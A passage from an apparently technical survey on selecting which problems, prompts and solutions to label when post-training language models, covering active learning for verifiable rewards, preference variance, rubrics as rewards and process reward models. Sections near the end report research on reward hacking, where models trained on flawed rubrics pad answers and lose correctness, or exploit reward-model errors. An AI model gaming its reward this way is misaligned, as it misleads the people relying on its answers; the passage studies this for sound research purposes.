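| Logic, Qwen3-4B | 26.3 | 29.6 | 12.8 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
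| Logic, Qwen3-8B | 9.4 | 10.5 | 29.8 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

CARE came within about one point of full supervision in three of the six cases and within two points in a fourth. Obtaining verified answers for random problems helped little or not at all in mathematics. On logic with Qwen3-8B, both random selection and label-free training left the model below its untrained score of 12.4%.

CARE even did better than selecting by the true gap, which uses answers that CARE doesn't have. The random, entropy and true-gap arms kept the majority-vote labels, including the wrong ones, for the 80% of problems they did not query, while CARE dropped most of its unqueried problems. When Wang and colleagues dropped the unqueried problems from the comparison arms too, those arms improved. Much of CARE's lead in the table therefore comes from excluding bad pseudo-labels rather than from choosing better problems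 to query. The choice still mattered, since replacing the value classifier with a random pick lowered CARE's accuracy.

The 20% budget may also understate how many answers are needed. It applies to each batch, and training went through the mathematics problems twice and the puzzles three times. If CARE queried different problems on each pass, it would need answers to as many as 40% of the mathematics problems and 60% of the puzzles.

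The experiments used stored answers instead of human annotators, so the answers arrived instantly. The mathematics run with Qwen3-4B processed about 540 batches in 22 hours, or roughly two and a half minutes per batch. Human annotators would have to solve 13 competition problems in that time, or training would have to wait for them. Asking annotators to solve more problems at once, but less often, would be more practical, but the predictions would then come from an older version of the model.

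### A score that needs the answers first

In *Learn More with Less*, Yi, Hu and colleagues (2026) first tested the classic selection rules by training Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10% of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. Selecting by perplexity, by two kinds of coverage or by asking a language model which problems looked useful gave test scores between 30.4% and 31.1%. Random selection gave 31.0% and training on everything gave 33.2%, so even a perfect rule could have gained only about two points over random selection in this setting.

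Yi and colleagues blame the classic rules' failure on attempts that are right but that the model considered improbable. Training tries to raise the probability of these attempts a long way, which produces large and unstable updates. They therefore look for problems on which the model's confidence matches its correctness. If U is the perplexity of an attempt, the score over K attempts is

r = (mean U of right attempts − mean U of wrong attempts) / s × √(K₁K₀/K²),

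where s is the standard deviation of U, and K₁ and K₀ are the numbers of right and wrong attempts. Suppose two right attempts have a perplexity of 1.2 and two wrong ones have 1.8. The score is then −1, a perfect match, and swapping the perplexities would make it +1. Yi and colleagues keep the problems with the lowest scores. A second version divides each attempt's advantage by its perplexity, so that it can rescore the problems in every batch as the model changes.

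With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, training on the 30% of each batch with the best consistency scores gave 72.9%, almost the same as the 73.2% from using all the problems. Random selection within each batch gave 68.2%. Choosing 30% of the problems once, before training, gave 72.1% with the consistency score and 70.8% with random selection.

Computing either version of the consistency score requires knowing which attempts are right, so every candidate problem needs a reference answer, including the 70% that the method then rejects. Using the score therefore saves no annotation, although Yi and colleagues present the method as a way to reduce annotation costs. The score can save some training computation, but the batch version still has to generate attempts for every problem before discarding most of them.

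Selecting problems by perplexity alone doesn't require answers, and it did nearly as well as the consistency score in the batch experiments. It scored 72.1% on MATH, 3.9 points above random selection, compared with a gain of 4.7 points for the consistency score. But random selection was unusually weak in that setting, and perplexity's lead is only 1.3 points over a random subset fixed before training, which scored 70.8%. Selecting 30% of each batch also saves less than 70% of the answers, because each batch brings new problems. Over 50 batches of 256, that comes to about 3,840 selections, which could cover half of the 7,500 problems.

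### Choosing problems without their answers

Two other 2026 methods choose problems before training starts, using few or no verified answers. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) introduces PivotTrace, which has the model attempt each problem once and counts how often its reasoning changes direction. The model attends unusually strongly to these turning points when it generates later words, so PivotTrace finds them by looking for peaks in attention. Attempts with more turning points tend to be wrong more often.

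To convert the counts into decisions, PivotTrace first has annotators answer 100 problems spread across the ranking. It uses their answers to estimate where the model's accuracy falls below 70% and below 30%. It discards problems above 70% as already mastered, uses majority-vote labels for those between 30% and 70%, and requests verified answers for those below 30%. When annotators answered randomly chosen problems, over 67% of their answers were unnecessary because the model's attempts already agreed on the right one.

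Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, propose SHIFT for much smaller budgets. It also uses one attempt per problem, and it measures how far the model's internal state moves between the start and end of its reasoning. If Δ(x) is that movement and d(x, S) is the distance from problem x to the nearest problem already selected, SHIFT repeatedly picks the problem with the largest

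log(1 + ‖Δ(x)‖) · d(x, S).

The model then trains only on the selected problems, without pseudo-labels. The table compares each method with random selection and with the best of the other label-free rules in the same study. The PivotTrace rows are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and all scores are in percent.

| Method and setting | Problems answered | Random | Best other rule | Method | All answers |
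|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PivotTrace, no problems discarded | 29.3% | 46.3 | 47.6 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| PivotTrace, 42% of problems discarded | 29.3% | 46.4 | 47.9 | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| SHIFT, MATH-500 | 7 of 350 | 53.7 | 60.0 | 62.7 | 66.0 |
| SHIFT, MATH-500 | 14 of 350 | 54.5 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| SHIFT, medical exam questions | 10 of about 10,200 | 45.3 | 48.9 | 50.4 | 52.2 |
| SHIFT, medical exam questions | 20 of about 10,200 | 47.4 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 52.2 |

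The evidence that PivotTrace reduces annotation is stronger. It reached 48.9% with 4,136 verified answers, compared with 47.7% for 8,272 verified answers to randomly chosen problems. It beat full supervision by only 0.3 points, so it is safer to treat those two as equal.

SHIFT beats random selection by a large margin, but on the 150-problem MATH-500 test it beat the best simple rule by only four problems (62.7% to 60.0%). Training on just seven random problems raised accuracy from 40.0% to 53.7%, which suggests that this training mostly elicits abilities the model already has. On a separate competition test, choosing 14 training problems by simple clustering gave 41.0%, compared with 36.1% for SHIFT. Wu and colleagues think coverage matters more as the budget grows.

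PivotTrace and CARE treat the hardest problems differently. PivotTrace requests verified answers where the model is least likely to be right, and for most of the problems it chose, fewer than 20% of the model's attempts were correct. CARE would drop such a problem if it predicted that no attempt would be correct. At a 5% chance of success per attempt, eight attempts include a correct answer only 34% of the time, so many of PivotTrace's verified answers may at first have no correct attempt to reinforce. Yi and colleagues found that training on the 30% of problems with the lowest success rates gave 68.3% on MATH, compared with 70.8% for a random subset. PivotTrace may avoid this result because it also trains on easier problems with pseudo-labels, and because the model becomes able to solve some of the hard ones as it improves. No study has compared the two methods directly.

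The benefit of selection also depends on how far random selection falls short of full supervision. PivotTrace and CARE both used Qwen3-4B and versions of the same mathematics collection. In the PivotTrace experiments, random selection finished 2.9 points below full supervision, which left little for better selection to recover. In the CARE experiments, it finished nine points below because training collapsed.

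How the unanswered problems are used can matter as much as which ones people answer. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods in one software framework. Its figures for PivotTrace match those in *Smart Picks in the Dark*, but the two papers share authors, so the match is not independent confirmation. In one test of pseudo-labels, Qwen3-8B trained with verified answers to 10% of its problems. A filter called GeoMin kept a pseudo-label only if the model's internal states resembled those from attempts already known to be right or wrong. Average accuracy on mathematics was 47.9%, compared with 46.7% when every problem had a verified answer.

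Skipping that check hurt performance on a loan-approval task with 500 labeled cases and 1,000 unlabeled ones. Yang, Zhu and colleagues scaled the scores so that training on the labeled cases alone gave 100. Adding majority-vote labels for all the unlabeled cases lowered the score to 97, while adding only those that passed GeoMin's filter raised it to 114.

Verified answers can be wrong too, and a matching final answer can follow from faulty reasoning that only checking each step would catch. In another experiment, Yang, Zhu and colleagues corrupted between 10% and 90% of the answers. They then replaced a supplied answer when the model's own majority answer stayed the same over time and became steadily more common. This improved average accuracy at every level of corruption, by up to 8.8 points on mathematics. It helped little when 90% of the answers were wrong and the errors were ones the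 model tended to make. The supplied answers and the majority vote then contain the same mistakes, so disagreement between them no longer shows which answers a person should recheck.

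## Choosing prompts, tasks and written instructions

Every preference comparison and verified answer begins with a prompt. Developers can collect prompts cheaply from user conversations and existing datasets, but human responses and judgments are expensive, so developers have to choose which prompts receive them. People can also write text that applies to many items at once, such as a task instruction or a list of grading criteria. This text can replace many separate labels, but a mistake in it affects every item it covers.

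### Tasks that depend on the wording

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on many tasks, each with a written instruction, so that the model learns to follow instructions it has never seen. Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Active Instruction Tuning*, choose the tasks on which small changes to the instruction affect the model most. They compute a score called prompt uncertainty:

1. The model answers ten unlabeled examples of the task, and the system records the probability of each answer.
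2. The system makes 20 altered copies of the instruction, dropping each word with a probability of 0.2.
3. It computes the probability of the same answers under each altered copy.
4. It averages the absolute changes in probability.

For n examples and k altered copies, the score is

U = (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ,₀ − pᵢ,ⱼ|,

where pᵢ,₀ is the probability of answer i under the original instruction and pᵢ,ⱼ its probability under copy j. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 at first and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 under three copies, the changes are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and their average is 0.2.

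Prompt sensitivity can make other selection scores unreliable, but Kung and colleagues treat it as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. In a test that supports this view, they trained a model on four word-analogy tasks, and its prompt uncertainty fell by 0.039 on four other analogy tasks but by only 0.0018 on 620 unrelated tasks.

The main experiment began by training a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 68 random tasks, then added 68 tasks per round from a pool of 620. On 119 unseen tasks, choosing training tasks by prompt uncertainty beat random selection by 0.7 to 0.8 points at every size from 136 to 340 tasks, as measured by Rouge-L, which compares the wording of an output with a reference answer. The model scored 47.9 with 272 tasks chosen by prompt uncertainty and 47.6 with 340 random ones. Each task came with 200 labeled examples, so using 68 fewer tasks would spare annotators 13,600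 labels if the tasks were new.

Selecting instructions produced a less clear gain in a test with human judges. Kung and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on instructions selected from a collection of 52,000, and crowd workers compared its answers to 252 test instructions with those of a model trained on randomly chosen instructions. At four training-set sizes up to 8,000 instructions, the model trained on selected instructions won 8 to 13 more comparisons than it lost. Its best result was 101 wins to 88 losses, a difference that two equally good models could easily produce by chance. With 16,000 instructions, selection showed no advantage when GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged the answers.

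Kung and colleagues also separated tasks that confuse the model from tasks that are hard. On a hard task, the model gives its answer a low probability no matter how the instruction is worded. Training on these tasks brought no benefit. Similarly, training on the mathematics problems with the lowest success rates did worse than training on random ones.

### Prompts whose responses differ

A prompt can also waste annotators' time because all the responses to it are equally good. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, contrast "Are you an AI assistant?", which gets nearly the same answer every time, with "How to hack a computer?", which may get instructions or a refusal. To tell such prompts apart, they sample five responses to each and score them with a reward model. They then use the Bradley-Terry formula to find the probability pᵢⱼ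 that response i would beat response j. The preference variance of a prompt with n responses is

PVar = (1/(n(n − 1))) Σ (pᵢⱼ − 0.5)², summed over all i ≠ j.

The mean is 0.5 because the sum includes each pair in both orders. If three responses have scores of 2.2, 0 and 0, two pairs have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.5, so the preference variance is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/3, or about 0.107. The maximum possible variance is 0.25.

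Preference variance is high when a single reward model gives the responses very different scores, so it is closer to the large-gap rule than to the variance across a committee.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's DPO update is at most a constant times PVar^(1/3), where PVar is the prompt's preference variance. The proof splits response pairs by whether their preference probability is within c of 0.5. Pairs within that range contribute at most an amount proportional to c, and the others make up at most PVar/c² of all pairs. Choosing c to balance the two gives the cube root. A prompt with almost no preference variance can therefore produce only a very small update. The bound doesn't show that a high-variance prompt produces a large update, or that a large update improves the model.

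Guo and colleagues trained on half of the prompts in each dataset, pairing the highest-scoring response to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length.

| Model and prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
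| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral 7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The gains over random selection range from 0.2 to 3.4 points. The same reward model chose the prompts and labeled the pairs, so the result may not carry over to human annotators who disagree with it.

With the stored labels in UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for all of them. But Guo and colleagues report no result for a random 10%, which might also have beaten the full set, since *Olmo 3* found that DPO does not steadily improve with more data. They also describe the labels as human, although GPT-4 produced them, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025).

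Lee and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about variance. For each prompt, they score the responses, usually by similarity to a reference answer from GPT-4o, and compute the mean and variance of the scores. They put the third of prompts with the highest variance in one group and split the rest by mean score into a high-quality and a low-quality group. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after training on each group from UltraFeedback.

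| Model and training method | Random third | High variance | Low variance, low quality | Low variance, high quality | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 6.8% | 6.9% | 7.2% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 4.8% | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 13.5% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 4.9% | 4.2% | 5.2% | 25.2% | 17.5% |

Lee and colleagues argue that a large difference in quality between two responses makes the choice trivial, so the model learns little from the label. Their table suggests that quality matters more than variance. With Llama-3-8B, the gap in results between the two low-variance groups is far larger than the gap between the low-variance, low-quality group and the high-variance group. They also didn't divide the high-variance prompts by quality, so they never separately tested prompts with one excellent and one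 poor response.

The training data may explain the rest of the conflict. Guo and colleagues trained finished chat models on the models' own responses, while Lee and colleagues started from models with only supervised fine-tuning and used responses already in the dataset. Neither study tested the other's rule on the same responses.

On a dataset with human labels, the high-quality, low-variance group beat a random third by only 0.5 points with DPO and 0.7 with SimPO. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.67 for a human preference label and put a GPT-4o reference score at about $0.005. At those prices, scoring three prompts for each one sent to an annotator would add about 2% to the cost of labeling, so even a small gain could justify it.

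Random selection remains competitive at larger scale. The *Olmo 3* developers began preference training with 100,000 prompts drawn almost uniformly at random and found this mix hard to improve on. When coding prompts made up an extra half of the mix, scores on coding tests fell.

### More prompts or more responses

A fixed number of comparisons can cover many prompts once or a few prompts many times. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) tested this choice for reward models, with up to 11,000 mathematics questions and 5 to 40 solutions to each. For the same amount of training data, more questions worked better than more solutions per question.

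Extra responses can still help a developer find a better pair, but pairing the best response with the worst isn't necessarily the best choice. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), which sampled up to 400 responses per prompt, reports that such pairs gave the lowest DPO training loss but not the best model. Pairs with a less extreme losing response worked better. The worst response is likely to be worse in a larger sample, so the choice of losing response matters more as the sample grows.

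In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a new problem may need a person to answer it, but another attempt at an existing problem needs only computing time. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) fixed the number of attempts per update at 256. Across six combinations of model and dataset, making eight attempts at each of 32 problems gave test accuracy 1 to 16 percentage points higher than making one attempt at each of 256 problems.

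More attempts per problem are not always better. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends fewer problems and more attempts at each when training can repeat them, but suggests more problems per batch when it can't. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (2025) found that using more problems per update made models more likely to succeed on a single attempt, while more attempts at hard problems made them more likely to succeed at least once in several attempts.

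All three studies varied the number of problems in each update, which can differ from the number of answers people had to supply. They suggest that a developer with few verified answers should have the model make more attempts at each problem before buying more answers. For human preference comparisons, where each additional pair takes an annotator's time, the evidence favors spending that time on new prompts.

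### What a written prompt is worth in labels

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how many labeled examples a written prompt could replace. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters) in two ways. The first used a new output layer that had to learn what each class meant from the labels alone. The second added a written question with a blank after the text, and the model filled in the blank with a word such as "yes" or "no".

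For each level of accuracy that both versions reached, Le Scao and Rush counted how many more examples the version without a prompt needed. They then averaged these differences over the range. If the difference were 300 examples at 70% accuracy and rose steadily to 500 at 80%, the prompt would be worth 400 examples.

They also replaced the answer words with random first names, which the model could connect to the classes only through training.

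| Task | Normal answer words | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 | 3,355 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 752 | 453 |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 282 | −122 |
| CB (another small test like MNLI) | 90 | 12 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | −424 | −70 |

On MNLI, which has more than 390,000 training examples, the prompt kept almost all of its benefit when random names replaced the answer words. The model had enough data to learn what the names meant, and the form of the question still helped. On CB, which has only 250 examples, most of the benefit came from the meaning of the answer words. On WiC, the prompt made performance worse.

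The figures come from a 2021 study of one small model, and the value of a prompt depends on how many labels the developer already has. For instance, the two-example prompt in Mallen and Belrose's experiments helped most at the smallest budget. But the 2021 study shows why written instructions can be such efficient supervision, since one person wrote a sentence that was as useful as about 3,500 MNLI labels.

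### Rubrics as reusable supervision

For open-ended answers, a rubric can do similar work. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each prompt its own rubric and have a language model check every response against it. In the simplest version, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.

One of their medical questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with only about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria weighted 1.0 each, three important ones at 0.7, one optional one at 0.3 and one pitfall to avoid at 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that meets every criterion except the essential one for the recommended dose would still score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

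To compare sources of supervision, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations, and tested it on 1,000 others. For the rubric methods, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating instead of adding up the weights.

| Supervision | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
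| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians may therefore not need to write the criteria themselves if they supply good reference answers. The test favors rubrics in general, because HealthBench also grades responses with physician-written rubrics.

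Later work gives mixed evidence on whether model-written rubrics can replace those written by experts. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics lacked the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a model writes several rubrics, chooses the one that best separates sample responses, and revises it. This method uses no human preference labels, and its scores agreed with those from expert rubrics 9% more closely than the best earlier automatic method's did.

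People can also correct the instructions for writing rubrics. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model's first rubrics for research papers gave model-written text higher scores than expert writing because they rewarded sections that listed every claim and result. An automatic process then used a small set of expert examples to revise the rubric-writing prompt, and by the fourth revision the expert writing scored higher.

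The time needed to produce a preference label varies widely. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), an annotator took about 57 seconds to compare two chat responses, while *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reports 419 seconds for two long answers to a difficult question. In *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers spent 242 hours on 3,069 judgments, roughly half of them rubric scores and half comparisons. Their time was valued at $48,500, so each judgment averaged nearly five minutes and $16.

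If an expert needed half an hour to write a rubric, they could make about six of these legal judgments in the same time. The rubric could then be used to score every new response to its prompt. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on prompts with an average of 7.4 expert-checked criteria each. Over 50 updates, with 32 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt, a judge model made about 95,000 checks for roughly $12. The average score on 81 held-out prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, but this estimate is biased upward because the same prompts were used to choose which version of the model to report.

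A reward model trained on comparisons can also score responses to new prompts, while a detailed rubric usually applies to only one prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one generic rubric for every prompt, but it did worse because it missed the specific requirements of each question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) combines comparisons and rubrics. Annotators spend 10 to 15 minutes comparing two research reports, and a model learns from their choices to write rubrics for individual questions.

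### How a wrong criterion spreads

Other comparisons can outweigh the mistake when one annotator wrongly prefers an answer because it includes a needless warning. But if every rubric in a dataset rewards such warnings, the model receives the same wrong signal on every prompt.

GRPO can magnify even a small error of this kind. Suppose eight responses are equally good, but the two that add the warning earn 0.65 and the other six earn 0.60. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the two get advantages of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, the same as if only those two had solved a mathematics problem. Other differences between responses would usually dilute the effect, but a small weight alone does not make the criterion harmless.

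Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found such an error throughout a collection of automatically generated rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% covered correctness or things to avoid. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts with these rubrics, then asked three frontier models to compare its responses with those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

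Physician-written rubrics in HealthBench show a milder form of the same imbalance, placing 76% of their weight on inclusion. A weak judge adds errors. When GPT-4o-mini checked the medical responses during training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

Even correct criteria can lead to bad answers if the reward simply adds them up. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its coverage of HealthBench criteria from 26.6% to 32.1%. But its score on separate physician criteria, which measure whether the response makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria.

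The flaw was visible before training in a test on 300 clinical cases. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. The proposed remedy groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. It also adds a failure condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the physician-criteria score to 36.8% and coverage to 35.0% without new human judgments. The untrained model still scored much higher on the physician criteria.

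*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out criteria at random during training, so no single one influences every update. This limits the damage from a bad criterion but doesn't add missing ones. When Gunjal and colleagues removed model-written pitfalls from their rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that writing useful pitfalls requires a person who can anticipate serious mistakes. Experts might therefore help more by specifying what an answer must avoid than by adding to what it should contain. Mahmoud and colleagues leave testing such criteria to future work.

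## Choosing where to ask for rationales and step-by-step judgments

A rationale gives the model the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer itself. Suppose a bag holds 20 cookies, a box holds four bags and each cookie has 20 calories. If the question is how many calories are in a box, a label would be just the number 1,600. A rationale would add that the box holds 20 × 4 = 80 cookies, which contain 80 × 20 = 1,600 calories.

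Rationales take more time than labels because somebody has to write the steps and check them. People can also judge the steps in a model's solution. In both cases, the developer has to decide which items deserve the extra time, and whether it would be better spent collecting several plain answers.

### Writing out the reasoning for a few questions

Chain-of-thought prompting puts solved examples with their reasoning into the prompt, so that the model writes out its own steps before answering a new question. Early prompts used a handful of questions that researchers had picked at random or made up. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, introduced Active-Prompt, which picks the questions on which the model is least consistent:

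1. The model answers each of up to 1,000 candidate questions ten times.
2. The system scores how much the ten answers differ.
3. A person writes the reasoning and answer for the four to eight questions with the highest scores.
4. These examples go into the prompt for every test question.

The simplest score is the number of different answers divided by the number of attempts. If the model answers 12 seven times, 15 twice and 18 once, the score is 3/10. A split of four, three and three also scores 3/10, although it indicates more uncertainty. Entropy separates the two cases, with a value of 0.80 for the first and 1.09 for the second. It also works better on yes-or-no questions, where counting different answers produces many ties.

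To measure the effect of selection, Diao and colleagues had the same person write reasoning for randomly chosen questions. The accuracies below are in percent. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and both models are early OpenAI models.

| Test and model | Random questions | Most different answers | Highest entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, text-davinci-002 | 71.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |
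| Eight tasks, code-davinci-002 | 79.4 | 80.9 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, text-davinci-002 | 63.9 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
| GSM8K, code-davinci-002 | 78.6 | 82.2 | 83.4 |

How well the solutions were written also mattered. When Diao and colleagues kept the selected GSM8K questions but used the dataset's own solutions, accuracy with code-davinci-002 rose from 82.2% to 84.0%. This 1.8-point gain is half the 3.6-point gain from selecting the questions. Selecting questions by the model's stated confidence did not work, because the model was overconfident.

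Questions that are difficult for one model can also be useful for another. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 78.7% on GSM8K with questions selected using Llama 2 70B and 77.1% with questions selected using GPT-3.5 Turbo itself, so a developer may not need new rationales for every new model.

These results seem to conflict with those of Margatina and colleagues, who found that uncertain examples did worse than random ones in classification prompts. Part of the difference is that Margatina and colleagues measured uncertainty by perplexity. Ten conflicting answers are better evidence than high perplexity that the model can't solve a question, and Diao and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply as disagreement among the answers rose.

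The written reasoning probably matters more. A difficult example with only a label gives the model the right answer but not the steps to reach it. Including the steps shows how to solve the kind of problem the model gets wrong. This would explain why the entropy rule did worse than random choice in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, where the examples had labels but no reasoning. A cleaner test would use the same uncertain questions with and without the steps.

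Current models learn to write out their reasoning during training, so a few examples in the prompt probably matter less than they did in 2023. People can then judge a model's steps instead of writing their own.

### Judging a solution step by step

Outcome supervision trains a reward model on whether the final answer to a problem is right. Process supervision trains it on whether each step is right, which produces a process reward model. At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected the best-known set of human step labels for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Annotators read solutions that a model based on GPT-4 had written to competition problems, marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, and stopped at the first negative one. The training set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution.

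The process reward model estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution, so one doubtful step can lower the score sharply. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25.

Lightman and colleagues used the score to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which only the kind of label differed. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

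Step labels help most on hard problems. If a model fails a problem 90% of the time, an outcome label provides only 0.47 bits of information on average, because failure is the expected result. If a wrong solution has ten steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, locating it provides another 3.3 bits.

Step labels take much more human work than outcome labels when there is an answer key, because a program can check final answers against the key but a person has to judge the steps. Without a key, annotators have to look for the first mistake anyway to tell whether a solution is right, so recording where it occurs takes little more time. Lightman and colleagues had annotators stop at the first error partly to keep the human effort similar for the two kinds of supervision.

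Collecting step-by-step judgments was more efficient when a model wrote the whole solution in advance than when annotators had to steer it. At first, annotators judged several alternatives for each step and could write their own if all were wrong, but many solutions got stuck in long runs of correct but useless steps. About 95% of the labels came from the later phase, which used these prewritten solutions.

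### Choosing which solutions to judge

For most of the data collection, Lightman and colleagues sent annotators convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that the current process reward model scored highly but that reached a wrong final answer. If the answer key is right, the reward model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each. Labeling a solution with an obvious error would improve the model much less. Only 13% of the solutions in this phase reached the right answer, but 74% of the labeled steps were correct, because most wrong solutions begin with correct steps.

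Human labels were too expensive for a comparison with random selection, so the large reward model replaced human annotators in labeling data for smaller ones. A small selector model scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions chosen, 80% were convincing wrong answers and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. Selecting solutions this way was an estimated 2.6 times or so as data-efficient as random selection, based on the slopes of lines fitted to the results.

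The gain fell slightly below the trend with 200 solutions per problem. Lightman and colleagues suspect that the selected solutions lacked variety, because 200 is a fifth of the pool. They also retrained the selector as labels arrived, as they had done with the reward model during the human data collection, but this made the process unstable and brought no further gain.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* introduces ActPRM, which needs no answer key. It trains an ensemble of small output layers on a shared language model. Let μ be the average of their predictions for a step and σ the standard deviation. The first predicted error is the first step with μ below 0.5. ActPRM requests labels for a solution if, at any step up to and including that one,

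max(μ, 1 − μ) < 0.95 or σ > 0.005.

Suppose the ensemble's average probabilities that four steps are correct are 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.60, and its members agree closely. The first predicted error is step three, which the ensemble gives a 98% probability of being wrong. ActPRM skips the solution, because the uncertain fourth step comes after the error and needs no label. If the third average were 0.30, the predicted probability of an error there would be only 70%, and ActPRM would select the solution for labeling.

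In a test with 100,000 solutions, ActPRM needed half the labels to match training on all of them. With that half, it scored 3.3 points higher than with random selection on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution. The developers chose ActPRM's two thresholds by comparing 12 combinations on the same benchmark, which may inflate the chosen setting's score, but most of the other combinations also beat random selection.

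At a larger scale, ActPRM kept 563,030 of about 1.06 million solutions for labeling, 47% fewer than labeling them all. The resulting model scored 75.0% on ProcessBench, compared with 74.3% for the best earlier model of its size. It scored 65.5% on PRMBench, a benchmark built by inserting errors into correct solutions. Training on 256,000 of the solutions ActPRM had kept also gave better results than training on the same number drawn from the full pool.

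All of these labels came from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, so the saving is in computation, not human time. QwQ-32B scores 81.6% on ProcessBench, so its labels contain mistakes. A comparable model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored only about 56%. PRM800K covers different problems and far fewer solutions, so this gap doesn't show that people judge steps worse than QwQ-32B does.

The two selection rules differ on some of the most useful items. If a reward model rates every step of a solution as correct with high confidence but the final answer is wrong, ActPRM skips the solution, while Lightman and colleagues would send it to an annotator first. A developer with answer keys could therefore use ActPRM's rule for most solutions and also send annotators the ones that the model confidently rates as correct but that have wrong final answers.

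Formal verification tools can now judge some steps without a human or a model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work that uses these tools instead of human labels to train step verifiers. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that when a process reward model is used in reinforcement learning, the main model can learn to exploit its errors without reasoning any better. Human step labels are likely to be most useful where no formal tool applies, and on the kinds of solutions that fool the reward model during training.

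### Giving reasons for a preference

A preference comparison doesn't reveal why the annotator chose one response. The winner might be shorter, more accurate or more polite, and a model can easily learn the wrong one of these. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a written reason to each pair and train the model to produce it. If r is the reason for preferring A to B on prompt x, the new loss is

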